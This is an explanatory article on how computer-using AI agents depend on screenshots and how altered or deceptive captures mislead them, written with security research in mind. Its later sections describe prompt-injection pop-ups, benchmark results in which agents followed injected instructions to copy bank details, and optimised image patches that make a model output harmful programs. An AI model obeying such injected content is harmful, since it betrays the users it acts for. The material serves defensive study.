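# Trusting screenshots: how computer-using agents depend on captured pixels and how altered captures mislead them

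## How an agent gets its picture of the screen

A computer-using agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, by looking at the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer models that can do this. Google lists form filling, web application testing and research across websites among the uses. The agent is built around a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, including the agent's next action. The model has no direct access to the computer, so a separate program, the agent runtime, takes the screenshots, sends them to the model and carries out the actions it returns.

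The screenshots are therefore often the model's only source of information about the screen, and they can differ from it. Software can alter the image before it reaches the model, resizing can change what it shows, and the display can change while the model is still working. The model's clicks still go to the real screen and land on whatever is there. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers studied this mismatch as a distinct weakness.

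### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, describes the cycle through which Claude models operate a computer, which Anthropic calls the agent loop. After a user states a task, the model requests an action, typically a screenshot first, and the developer's application takes the screenshot and returns it. The model then requests a click or some typing, and the application performs it and reports back. This repeats until the model replies with only text or the application reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

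The other large providers' loops differ only in detail. Google divides the loop into four steps: send the request with a screenshot, receive a suggested action, carry it out, and capture the new state. Google's sample code waits for the page to load after each action, then pauses one more second before taking the next screenshot. Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft mapped the loop to find where an attacker could get in. Their paper, *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025), divides it into five stages: perception, context integration (joining the new observation to the task and the history), reasoning, action and feedback.

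Anthropic and OpenAI both let the model return several actions from one screenshot, such as clicking a search box and then typing a phrase, with a new screenshot only at the end. The phrase goes into whatever the click selected, even if that isn't the search box. Anthropic tells developers to stop such a batch at the first failure, but a click on the wrong button doesn't count as a failure, because the mouse did click and the runtime returns "OK". Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests a prompt that asks for a new screenshot after every step.

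For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends a variant in which the model writes a short program that moves the mouse, types and captures the screen. The loop is otherwise the same, but the model's code determines when the runtime takes screenshots and which ones it returns to the model.

### One frame, from the application to the model

The capture pipeline is every step between what an application draws and the pixels the model receives. On a Linux desktop, a single frame passes through it like this:

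1. The application draws. A browser, say, paints a page with a button into its own window.
2. The system combines the windows. It stacks everything that is open, in order, and writes the result into the frame buffer, the memory that holds the image for the display. An overlay (a window or page element on top of another, sometimes transparent) merges with whatever lies beneath it. From here on there are only colours, and the image carries no record of which program painted which pixel.
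3. A capture call reads the frame buffer and makes a copy.
4. A file or a stream carries the copy to the agent runtime.
5. The runtime resizes the copy if it is too large, compresses it as a PNG or JPEG image, and encodes that as base64, a way of writing binary data in ordinary text characters.
6. The model receives the image as part of a message and processes it in small blocks. Anthropic counts one visual token, its unit of size and cost, for each block of 28 by 28 pixels.

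The first three steps do not need a monitor. Anthropic's reference set-up runs on Xvfb, a "virtual framebuffer" that keeps the whole desktop in memory, so the agent's real screen may be one that no person ever looks at. On a phone, it is less obvious what counts as the real screen, because the owner sees the glass while the agent gets the frame buffer.

### Four capture routes

The simplest setup is on Linux. OpenAI gives a recipe for running a Debian desktop inside a container, an isolated environment on the developer's machine, with Xvfb as its display and Firefox as its browser. Helper programs outside the container send it commands to take screenshots and produce mouse and keyboard events. If a Python program controls the desktop through PyAutoGUI, a library for automating mouse and keyboard, OpenAI asks for a screenshot utility such as scrot and says the browser and the library must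 use the same display. Otherwise, even without an attacker, the agent would capture one screen and click on another.

With a remote desktop, the screen is on someone else's machine. A developer can rent one from a provider such as Daytona and write an adapter for it. OpenAI explains in its Daytona example that its tool works with any object that has the right methods, including a screenshot method that returns a base64-encoded PNG. The provider's software captures the screen and sends the image over a network to the adapter, which passes it to the tool. The interface does not require the image to come from any particular source.

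In a browser, the runtime can capture the page instead of the desktop. Google's example uses Playwright, a library for controlling browsers from a program, to get an image of the page from the browser itself. The image shows only the page, so it leaves out the address bar, the window frame and any system dialog in front of the browser. Google's sample code partly makes up for this by sending the current web address as text.

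The process has the most steps on Android phones. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes it for agents that run on a PC and control the phone from there. The agent sends a capture request through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), an interface for software developers that the phone's owner has to switch on. The phone then captures its display. Some agents have the phone save the image to shared storage, which other apps can access with the right permission, and the PC then fetches the file. Next, the agent draws numbered boxes around the buttons and fields and sends the marked-up image to the model. The model returns an instruction such as "tap element 3", which the agent converts into touch coordinates and sends to the phone through ADB.

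On this last route, the agent edits the screenshot before the model receives it. Altered screenshots are therefore a normal part of the design, and "unaltered" can only mean that nobody made changes that the runtime doesn't account for.

### Scaling the coordinates

Models accept images only up to a certain size, so the runtime often has to shrink the screenshot and then convert the coordinates in the model's answer back to the screen's scale. A 2560×1600 screenshot, for example, is within Anthropic's current limit of 2576 pixels on the longer side but exceeds its limit of 4,784 visual tokens. Each block of 28×28 pixels takes one token, and partial blocks count as whole ones, so the screenshot needs 92 × 58 = 5,336 tokens. Shrinking it by about 6 percent would be enough, but halving its width and height is simpler and gives 1280×800, one of the sizes Anthropic recommends for web applications.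 The smaller image uses 46 × 29 = 1,334 tokens.

The model finds the button in the small image and answers (320, 200), counting from the top left corner. The scale factor is 1280/2560 = 0.5, and the runtime divides by it:

(320 / 0.5, 200 / 0.5) = (640, 400)

It clicks there. If the runtime did not divide, it would click at (320, 200) on the large screen, well above and to the left of the button. The error grows with distance from the top-left corner. For a target at (2400, 1400), the click would land 1,200 pixels too far left and 700 too high.

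Dividing is sometimes a mistake. A Mac with a Retina display captures a 2×2 block of pixels for each unit of its click coordinates. If the 2560×1600 image came from such a machine, the Mac's click coordinates use a 1280×800 grid, so the correct place to click is (320, 200), as the model gave it.

Google avoids part of the problem by having its models give coordinates on a fixed grid from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the size of the image. The same button would be at (250, 250), which the runtime converts to pixels as 250/1000 × 2560 = 640 and 250/1000 × 1600 = 400. OpenAI asks developers to send screenshots at "original" detail, but says the service may still resize an image that exceeds the model's size limits. Developers who shrink the image themselves have to map the coordinates back. OpenAI reports strong results at 1440×900 and 1600×900.

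The part of the system that shrinks screenshots has changed over time. When Anthropic released its first computer-use tool in October 2024, the developer Simon Willison published the tool's instructions, which gave the model the screen's resolution. With early versions of the tool, the service also shrank oversized screenshots on arrival, so the model could be looking at an image of one size while the runtime interpreted its answers in another. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* ranks shrinking the image before sending it as the most effective single improvement to click accuracy. The toolset version dated August 2026 accepts no screen dimensions, takes every coordinate to refer to the image the runtime returned, and rejects images that are too large.

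Resizing also destroys detail. Halving a screenshot's width and height turns each square of four pixels into one, which may make small print unreadable. For such cases, Anthropic's toolset has a zoom action that captures one region at full resolution. An attacker can also exploit resizing with images that look different afterward.

### A click means nothing without its picture

In the worked example, the model outputs a left click at (320, 200). Whether that closes a window or deletes an account depends on what was in the picture. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, call such commands "semantically opaque" and contrast them with the calls of agents that work through a program's own interface. A call to delete a file names the operation and the file, so an access rule can refuse it. An access rule can't judge a click this way because it receives only the coordinates.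 Someone who reads the log afterwards can't tell what the click did either, unless the log includes the screenshots and they are accurate.

Google's newer models add a written intent to each action, for instance that a click is meant for the search box. This helps a reader follow the agent, but the model produces both the intent and the click's coordinates from the same screenshot, so if the screenshot is wrong, the intent will be wrong in the same way.

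### The trust assumption

Let *s* be the true screen at the moment of capture and *s′* the image the model receives. The model computes an action from the image, *a* = *f*(*s′*), and the runtime applies *a* to the real screen. The agent acts as if *s′* = *s* and the screen does not change before the action arrives.

Taken literally, both parts are false nearly all the time. The image has been through a resize, and a clock in the corner has ticked. What the agent needs is weaker: the action must still refer to the same thing. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, have a convenient notation for this. They write Bind(*a*, *s*) for the concrete element or value that an action *a* refers to when the screen is in state *s*. With *s*<sub>c</sub> for the state at check time, when the agent takes its screenshot, and *s*<sub>u</sub> for the state at use time, when the action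 reaches the page, the agent is vulnerable if

*s*<sub>c</sub> ≠ *s*<sub>u</sub> and Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>c</sub>) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>u</sub>).

The clock changes the state but not the binding, while a banner that pushes the page down changes both. The condition also covers a "Buy" button that stays in place while the price above it rises, because a binding can be a value as well as an element.

It helps to split the assumption into three claims, since different parties can break them.

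Faithful capture is the claim that the capture call returns what is really on the screen. The operating system, its display software, and anything that can interfere with the capture call can make this claim false. Zhang and colleagues observe that phone agents treat raw pixels as a faithful representation of the device, although the frame buffer can hold things the owner cannot see. A capture that includes those things is faithful if "on the screen" means in the frame buffer, but not if it means visible to the owner. The second meaning seems more useful wherever a person is supposed to be supervising.

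Unaltered relay is the claim that the captured image reaches the model without changes, other than those the runtime makes and accounts for. Any party that handles the image can make this claim false, including an app with access to the phone's shared storage, the company that hosts a remote desktop, or the runtime itself if an attacker has compromised it. Liu and colleagues point out that the runtime both delivers the image and carries out the click.

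"No change before the action" is the claim that the screen stays the same, in the respects that matter, during the observation-to-action gap, the time between taking a screenshot and carrying out the action chosen from it. The page can change during that gap without anyone having access to the agent. A website's own scripts can change it, and so can an advertisement that loads late, with no bad intent behind it. The agent can also cause the change itself, when the first click of a batch rearranges the page before the second. This is an example of a general flaw called TOCTOU (time of check to time of use), in which something changes after a program has checked it and before the program uses it. In the classic case, an attacker swaps a file between a permission check and the opening of the file. Operating systems address this by combining the check and the use in one indivisible step. Jiang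 and colleagues trace the agents' problem to the lack of any such step on the web. The browser treats an agent as just another source of clicks, and there is no standard way to keep the page from changing while a model spends several seconds on its answer.

The model can do little to test any of this from the image alone. Anthropic's format for sending screenshots has fields for the image type and data, and the company's sample code fills them with a fixed placeholder where a real program would put a capture. Anthropic advises developers to include metadata such as a timestamp, which would help expose an old screenshot, but the timestamp comes from the same runtime as the screenshot and is no more trustworthy. A runtime can check timing better than the model can. In one of OpenAI's examples, the program rechecks the permitted control's position just before clicking, because the page may have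 changed since the approval, and does not click if the control has moved.

Even if all three claims hold, the agent can still go wrong. It may fail at grounding, the task of finding the screen coordinates of the element it means to act on. Liu and colleagues regard this as the main cause of clicks on the wrong element. The screenshot may also be an accurate picture of a fake button, since the trust assumption covers only whether the screenshot matches the screen.

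### Why pixels

An agent can read an interface as structured text instead of a screenshot. A browser keeps a page's structure in its document object model (DOM), and most systems can supply an accessibility tree, a structured list of interface elements for screen readers and other software. Jiang and colleagues sort web agents into those that read structured text, those that read screenshots, and hybrids that use both.

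An agent that reads the tree receives lines such as "button: Search", each with a reference, and asks for a click on the reference. Playwright's server for AI agents works this way and needs neither screenshots nor guesses at coordinates. Anthropic has a separate toolset for web pages, described in its guide *Browser use tool*, in which the developer's program keeps the list that connects each reference to a page element. A reference still works after a layout shift that would make a coordinate wrong. Anthropic puts a screenshot at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 input tokens, and reading the tree of a typical page often takes fewer. A click on a reference can also be checked against a rule, because the reference identifies a named element.

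The tree's drawback is that it doesn't cover everything. According to Anthropic, it often has no useful entry for interfaces painted on a canvas (a blank area that a page fills with its own graphics), embedded video, remote desktops inside a page, very long lists that load in pieces, or frames from other websites. An entire remote desktop may appear in the tree as one unlabelled rectangle. Structured text also gives little information about how a page looks, which matters if the task concerns a chart or a layout. Screenshots have none of these gaps, since every program with a graphical interface ends up as pixels. Liu and colleagues see screenshots as attractive because an agent that works from the screen can operate software without a special integration for each task. That was probably the deciding reason for using them, since no other format covers everything for a developer who wants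 one agent for the browser, the spreadsheet and an old accounting program.

Agents now use both methods, depending on the interface. Anthropic advises developers to prefer element references on web pages with a usable tree and to use coordinates elsewhere. Its desktop tool relies only on screenshots and coordinates.

An agent that uses structured data still has to trust it. The tree is also a copy, made at one moment and passed along by the same runtime, and all three claims apply to it. The page's author largely controls what it contains, and a button's label need not match what the button does. The tree's advantage is that if an element has disappeared, a well-written program can recognise the old reference as stale and return an error, although Anthropic notes that its own service cannot detect this and leaves the check to the developer. A click at a coordinate such as (640, 400) produces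 no such error, because it lands on whatever is there at the time.

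## Before AI agents: displays and observations that could not be trusted

False displays and outdated checks were computer security problems long before AI agents began to read screenshots. They first affected ordinary programs and people at terminals, and research on agents has borrowed much of its vocabulary from the earlier work on these problems.

### The trusted path

On a shared computer of the 1970s, a user could write a program that imitated the login prompt, leave it running on a terminal and collect the password of the next person who sat down. The imitation could show exactly the same characters as the real prompt, so that person could not tell them apart by looking at the screen. One remedy known at the time was to press a control key before logging in. The key signed the terminal off, which a user's program could not imitate.

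The US Department of Defense made this a requirement in its 1985 criteria for grading the security of computer systems, often called the Orange Book. A trusted path is a mechanism through which a person at a terminal communicates directly with the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that enforce the system's security policy. Only the person or the trusted computing base can activate it, and other software cannot imitate it. The requirement starts at grade B2, which calls for a trusted path at login that only the user may start. Grade B3 extends it to other moments when the user must be sure of the connection, such as a change of security level, and requires the path to be "unmistakably distinguishable from other paths". Pressing Ctrl+Alt+Delete to log in to Windows works on the same principle.

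A computer-using agent normally has nothing like this. The model receives a genuine system dialog and a web page that imitates one by the same route, as the same kind of image.

### Hardy's confused deputy

A trusted path doesn't help if a program receives a genuine request and applies the wrong permission to it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about this happening at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare gave its compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could save statistics there on how customers used the programming language. The compiler also let each customer name a file for debugging output. One customer learned the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and gave that name. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing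 records.

The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct but became unsafe when Tymshare added the permission. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs because a ban on output to the system directory would block legitimate requests, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever a new one appeared. He attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer and its own licence, and no way to specify which one a particular write relied on. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some applications turned out to need more than two sources.

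Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it, even if they knew its name.

The phrase "confused deputy" was in print by 1976, but Hardy's compiler became the standard example. Liu and colleagues present their visual confused deputy as a generalisation of it. The errors differ, however, because the compiler wrote to exactly the file the customer had named, whereas the agent is wrong about what its click refers to. Unlike a capability, click coordinates also neither identify an object nor limit what a program may do to it.

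### Races between a check and a use

In a file-system TOCTOU race, a name stops referring to the object that the program checked. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) analyses these races in Unix. In its main example, a program with full administrative privileges saves data to a file for an ordinary user. It checks whether that user may write to the file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link of the same name to the system's password file, so the program writes to the password file instead. Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw in the feature that logged a session to a file.

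Bishop and Dilger give two conditions for an exploitable flaw. The program must leave an interval between the check and the use, and the attacker must be able to change what the file name refers to during that interval. If only trusted users can alter the directory, the interval is harmless. An agent that plans from screenshots always leaves such an interval, so its exposure depends largely on who can change the screen.

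The usual remedy is for a program to open the file first and then run its checks on the file descriptor, the number it receives when it opens the file. Unix looks up a path name each time a program uses it, but a descriptor stays attached to the file that was opened, so an attacker cannot substitute another file after the check. Old programs were hard to repair this way because they so often checked a file by name and then used it by name. Wei and Pu (2005), in *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, listed 224 pairs of file-system calls that could allow an attack.

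For agents, the binding condition of Jiang and colleagues expresses the same idea, with a screen coordinate in place of the path name.

### Deceiving people through the display

Clickjacking makes people click something they cannot see or have misread. Typically, the attacker's web page loads a page from another site, makes it transparent and places it over a harmless-looking button. When a visitor tries to click the button, the browser sends the click to the invisible page, where the visitor may be logged in. The other site receives what looks like an ordinary click from its own user. At the end of May 2010, a clickjacking worm tricked hundreds of thousands of Facebook users into "liking" a page, which recommended it to their friends.

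In *Clickjacking*, Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012) designed new variants of the attack that succeeded between 43 and 98 percent of the time, some of which could give access to a victim's webcam or email. They trace the problem to sensitive controls being shown out of context. A site can forbid other pages to embed it, but that would disable controls such as the Like button, which exist to be embedded. Their defence, InContext, detects a false picture by having the browser compare the control as it appears on the screen with the same control drawn by itself. It also guards against a picture that changes just before the click, by refusing clicks that come too soon after a change. A proposed web standard adopted the approach, but by 2014 researchers had built five attacks on human perception that bypassed the proposal, with success rates from 20 to 99 percent.

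On Android phones, the overlay could come from another app. In *Cloak and Dagger* (2017), Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues combined two Android permissions. One let an app draw over other apps, and the other let it use accessibility services, which can read the screen and operate it for the user. Android gave the first permission to apps from Google's store without asking the user. A malicious app could then cover the phone's settings with a harmless-looking display and lead the user to tap the hidden switches that granted the second. With both permissions, it could record typing, enter its own taps and hide the results behind another overlay. None of the 20 people in the user study suspected an attack.

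Banking malware used the same kind of concealment to hide thefts. URLZone, which the security company Finjan described in 2009, ran inside the browsers of German bank customers. The encrypted connection to the bank was genuine, but the malware altered the page after the browser decrypted it and before the customer saw it. After transferring money out of an account, it changed the balance and transactions on the screen so that the customer would not notice. Finjan put the thefts at about 300,000 euros in roughly three weeks. The bank's records were correct, so a customer who logged in from a clean computer would have seen the loss.

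### Confirming on a separate device

Malware in the browser can also change a payment on its way to the bank. For example, when a customer enters their landlord's account number, the malware can send the bank a thief's number instead and then show the landlord's number on the confirmation page. An ordinary one-time password doesn't prevent this, because the customer enters it willingly and the bank treats it as approval of whatever payment it received.

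Some banks responded by giving customers a small device with its own screen and a secret key that the computer can't read. The device displays the payee and the amount. If they are right, the customer presses a button, and the device computes a code from those details and the key. The bank repeats the calculation for the payment it has received and accepts the code only if it matches the result. If malware sends the device the thief's account details, the customer can see them on the screen. If it sends the landlord's details to the device but the thief's to the bank, the bank rejects the code because it doesn't match the payment. Since 2019, European Union rules have required codes tied to the amount and payee for most online payments.

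The method depends on the two devices being separate and on the customer reading the second screen. Some criminals got around it by also infecting the customer's phone to intercept codes sent by text message, and others by using the altered bank page to persuade customers that a real transfer was only a test. The method also suits payments unusually well because a payee and an amount fit on a tiny display, while many of an agent's actions can't be summarized that briefly.

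### A formal model of false observations

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, researchers have put the problem of false observations into mathematical form. The standard model is the Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the agent chooses an action according to its policy, and the world moves to a new state and pays a reward, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, add an adversary, written ν, that replaces the state *s* with a false one, ν(*s*), before the agent observes it. For a policy π and transition probabilities *p*, each step of this state-adversarial process is

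*a*<sub>t</sub> ~ π(· | ν(*s*<sub>t</sub>)), then *s*<sub>t+1</sub> ~ *p*(· | *s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>).

The agent chooses its action based on the altered state, but the action takes effect in the true state. The same thing happens when a computer-using agent acts on a false screenshot.

In the model, the adversary follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state, and it can only substitute states from a permitted set, usually close neighbours of the true state. Even so, in an example with three states, the policy that is best without an adversary gets no reward, because the adversary makes it choose the wrong action every time. A policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still gets some reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove that there may be no best policy against the strongest adversary, because doing better in one state can mean doing worse in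 another.

They do find that the loss from false observations is at most a constant times the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities for a true state and for any permitted false one. They therefore train agents to react almost identically to neighbouring states. A standard agent for the video game Pong won 21 to 0 without interference and lost 0 to 21 when an attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. An agent trained this way won 21 to 0 in both cases. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) then trained the agent and an adversary in alternation.

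This defence suits false observations that are nearly the same as the true ones. It does not suit an attack that relabels a "Delete" button as "Save", because an agent trained to treat the two images alike could not use the buttons properly. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) also found that defences weakened against larger changes. Randomized smoothing, which averages out small disturbances, improved performance under attack by an average of 61 percent when the attacker's budget for changes was 0.05, but by only 15 percent when it was 0.2. For training against a learned adversary, the figures were 10 and 8 percent.

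### False observations that look normal

The alternative is to detect the attack and stop. To study when that is possible, Franzmeyer and colleagues compare the probabilities of everything the agent observes and does without an attack, *P*, with the probabilities under attack, *P*<sub>ν</sub>. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*P* ‖ *P*<sub>ν</sub>), which is the average of log(*P*/*P*<sub>ν</sub>) over episodes without an attack. The larger it is, the faster a test can tell the two cases apart. An attack that changes the observations but has a divergence of zero is called a perfect illusory attack. No test on the agent's observations and actions can detect such an attack better than guessing, however long it runs.

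Franzmeyer and colleagues' simplest example has two states, A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. The agent sees the state, takes one action, and the episode ends. If the right action earns a reward of 2 in A and 1/2 in B, and a wrong action earns nothing, the average rewards match those they report.

| Attack | Shown in state A | Shown in state B | Episodes that show A | Average reward |
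|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | 1/3 | 1 |
| Always swap | B | A | 2/3 | 0 |
| Perfect illusory | B | A or B, equally often | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Without an attack, the agent earns 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. An attacker who always swaps the states reduces this to 0, but the agent now sees A twice as often as it should. The divergence is one third of a bit per episode, so after 30 episodes the evidence for an attack would typically be about 1,000 to 1.

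The illusory attacker always shows B when the state is A, and shows A in half the cases when the state is B. The agent sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as before, and the divergence is zero. The agent is right only in the half of the B cases that the attacker leaves alone, so it earns 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6. The attacker accepts doing slightly less damage so that the agent cannot detect the attack from its observations, even though the state is B every time the agent sees A.

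The result depends on several assumptions. The agent must not see its true rewards as it goes, since an average of 1/6 where it expected 1 would soon reveal the attack. The attacker must see the true state, know how the world normally behaves and control every observation. A second, honest source of information would defeat the attack, which is why a bank customer's separate device works. In the example, such a source would contradict the display in two thirds of all episodes. The world must also be partly random, because an agent that knew the starting state and could predict every change exactly would notice any false observation. The attack would stay hidden even if the agent distrusted the display, but the damage depends on the agent's trust. An agent that ignored the display and always took the action for A would earn 2/3.

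Tasks with many steps are harder for the attacker, because each false observation has to fit the earlier ones and the agent's actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues construct perfect attacks by choosing a plausible false starting state and simulating how the normal world would respond to each action. They also train approximate versions that keep the divergence below a set limit. In four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, an automatic detector caught earlier kinds of attack almost every time but seldom caught the approximate illusory ones. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also recognised the earlier attacks, but they judged the illusory ones unsuspicious about as often as normal recordings. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

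These simulations have at most 17 numbers in each state and follow fixed physical rules, so they are much simpler than a computer desktop. An agent on an unfamiliar website has only a rough idea of what the next screen should look like, which makes it easier to fool with a single false screenshot. Keeping up the deception is harder, because the agent's clicks have real effects that the attacker has to hide or explain in every later screenshot that would show them.

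## 2024 to 2025: accurate screenshots of deceptive content

In the first attacks on screenshot-based agents, the attacker put misleading content on the screen, such as an advertisement or a picture in a social media post, and the agent received an accurate screenshot of it. These attacks are forms of prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text or images it encounters for instructions.

### Instructions that anyone can read

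In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (November 2024), Zhang, Yu and Yang tested whether agents would click on pop-ups that experienced users ignore. Each pop-up showed a short summary of the user's own request, an instruction to click at certain coordinates and an "OK" label. The agents ran on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, they clicked the pop-up in 86 percent of the steps in which one appeared.

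The attack's success depended heavily on what the attacker knew. When GPT-4 Turbo worked from desktop screenshots alone, the rate at which it clicked the pop-ups fell from 93 to 54 percent if the attacker had to guess the user's request, and to 11 percent if the pop-up did not give its own coordinates. A fake virus warning, which requires no knowledge of the request, still drew clicks 90 percent of the time. To simplify the experiment, the researchers added the pop-ups to the agent's observations instead of serving them from a page, and clicking them had no effect.

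*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests what such attacks lead agents to do. Its 306 test cases use imitations of five services: Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. The user asks for something harmless, such as the cheapest pair of glasses. A pop-up, chat message or email then contains instructions to do something else, such as finding a file with bank details and copying them into a form. A person would usually notice the trick, but the scenario assumes that nobody is watching the agent.

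Two of the eight agents used Anthropic's computer-use framework and had full control of a machine. The other six ran in Browser Use, an open-source framework for agents that work only in a browser. Three language models voted on whether each agent had attempted the malicious task and whether it had completed it. Their majority verdicts matched human judgements in 98 percent of cases for attempts and 95 percent for completions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent completed the task.

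| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, full computer | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, full computer | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5, browser | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o, browser | 87.7 | 84.2 | 49.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 96.5 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 46.7 |
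| Llama 4 Maverick, browser | 73.7 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 53.3 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, browser | 79.0 | 75.4 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 41.7 |

Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates in the first two rows partly to Anthropic's extra defences. Their results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they ran in both frameworks, only partly support this explanation. The model did much better with Anthropic's framework on Amazon but worse on Messenger. The two frameworks also faced different malicious tasks, and the browser agents could read the injected instructions in the page's code as well as see them. The table therefore can't isolate the effect of the defences or of vision.

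Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 97 percent of email cases when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but in 17 percent when the user had asked for a summary. An instruction to send something probably fits better with the task when the agent is already writing emails. Adding a warning to the models' standing instructions lowered the rate of attempts for some agents and services and raised it for others.

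Newer models resist injected instructions better, at least in some settings, so the rates in the table are a poor guide to the best current models. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attacks on the later Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases after 15 attempts.

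### Instructions hidden in the pixels

An attacker can also mislead an agent without readable text, by slightly changing the pixels in part of a picture so that a model that sees it writes text the attacker chose. The altered part, called a Malicious Image Patch, looks ordinary to a person. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) put such patches in a desktop wallpaper and in an image posted on the social network Bluesky. Each patch covered about a seventh of the screenshot. They targeted a Windows agent that used open models from the Llama 3.2 Vision family.

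The attacker first chooses a target output *y*, the complete text of a short program that the agent runtime would carry out. One of the two test programs opened a pornographic website, and the other was meant to overload the computer's memory. The attacker shows the model a screenshot with the patch and calculates how likely the model is to write each token (a word or part of a word) of *y*. Because the model is a mathematical function, the attacker can also calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect those probabilities. They adjust the pixels in the helpful direction and repeat this thousands of times. In simplified form, they look for the change δ that minimises

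*L*(*f*(*p*, *q*(*s*<sub>m</sub> + δ)), *y*), with |δ| ≤ ε inside the patch and δ = 0 outside it.

Here *s*<sub>m</sub> is the screenshot with the agent's own markings, *q* is the resizing step, *p* is all the text the model receives, and *f* is the model. The loss *L* is large when the model is unlikely to write *y*, and the limit ε keeps the change hard to see.

Aichberger and colleagues stopped when every token of *y* had a probability above 99 percent. A model that always picks the most likely token then writes *y* exactly. But many models choose tokens partly at random, so the chance of an error grows with the length of the program. For the 52-token website program, the threshold guarantees only a 0.99<sup>52</sup> ≈ 59 percent chance of an exact copy.

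The attacker's image reaches the model only through the capture pipeline, and each step could destroy the pattern. A screenshot stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the optimisation rounds every change to a whole number. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so the researchers included a smooth approximation of resizing in the calculation so that their patches would still work after the screenshot was shrunk.

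The screen parser, which draws the agent's numbered boxes and describes them to the model in words, was harder to deal with. A box across the patch would cover part of the pattern, and any change in the boxes would change the description. The optimisation needs a kind of calculation that the parser does not allow, so Aichberger and colleagues ran the parser first, chose an area without boxes and optimised the patch on the marked-up image. They checked regularly for boxes in the patch, and none ever appeared.

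### How far a patch works elsewhere

A patch that the researchers optimised for one request and one screenshot worked every time on that pair. It often worked with other requests, but never on a different screenshot. They then optimised each patch on all combinations of 12 requests and 12 screenshots, so that it could not rely on the details of any one request or screenshot. This took 20,000 to 28,000 steps, compared with 600 to 3,000 for a single pair.

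On 12 new requests and 12 new screenshots, these patches worked every time if the model always picked the most likely token, and 75 to 90 percent of the time if it sampled at random. But the new screenshots closely resembled the old ones. The desktop icons had moved but did not cover the patch, and the Bluesky feed had different posts but still showed the patch first.

Other changes weakened the attack. With a different screen parser, the success rate without random sampling ranged from 40 to 98 percent, depending on the program and the setting. When the agent had to open a browser and find Bluesky first, the model's input also included the agent's earlier steps, and the success rate on new screens was 67 percent for the memory program and 42 percent for the website.

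Changing the model usually stopped the attack. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one patch for three Llama models together, and it worked at least 92 percent of the time on each, but it failed on a fourth Llama model they had left out. The method also needs the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep secret for their main models. In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) optimised inconspicuous patches against web agents, and they likewise describe transfer to models they can't inspect as inherently limited.

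That limit may be temporary. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), from September, describes an injection attack that repeatedly queries a commercial model and uses the answers to improve the image, without access to the weights. The attack had high success rates in making leading commercial models produce exact outputs that would correspond to harmful actions.

### From the model's output to the computer

Aichberger and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model wrote the target program exactly, so they measured the model's output, not whether the action was carried out. They also added the patches to the screenshots instead of displaying them on a live page. In *AgentHijack*, published in September, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) put patches on working web pages and tracked the attacks' effects on the computer.

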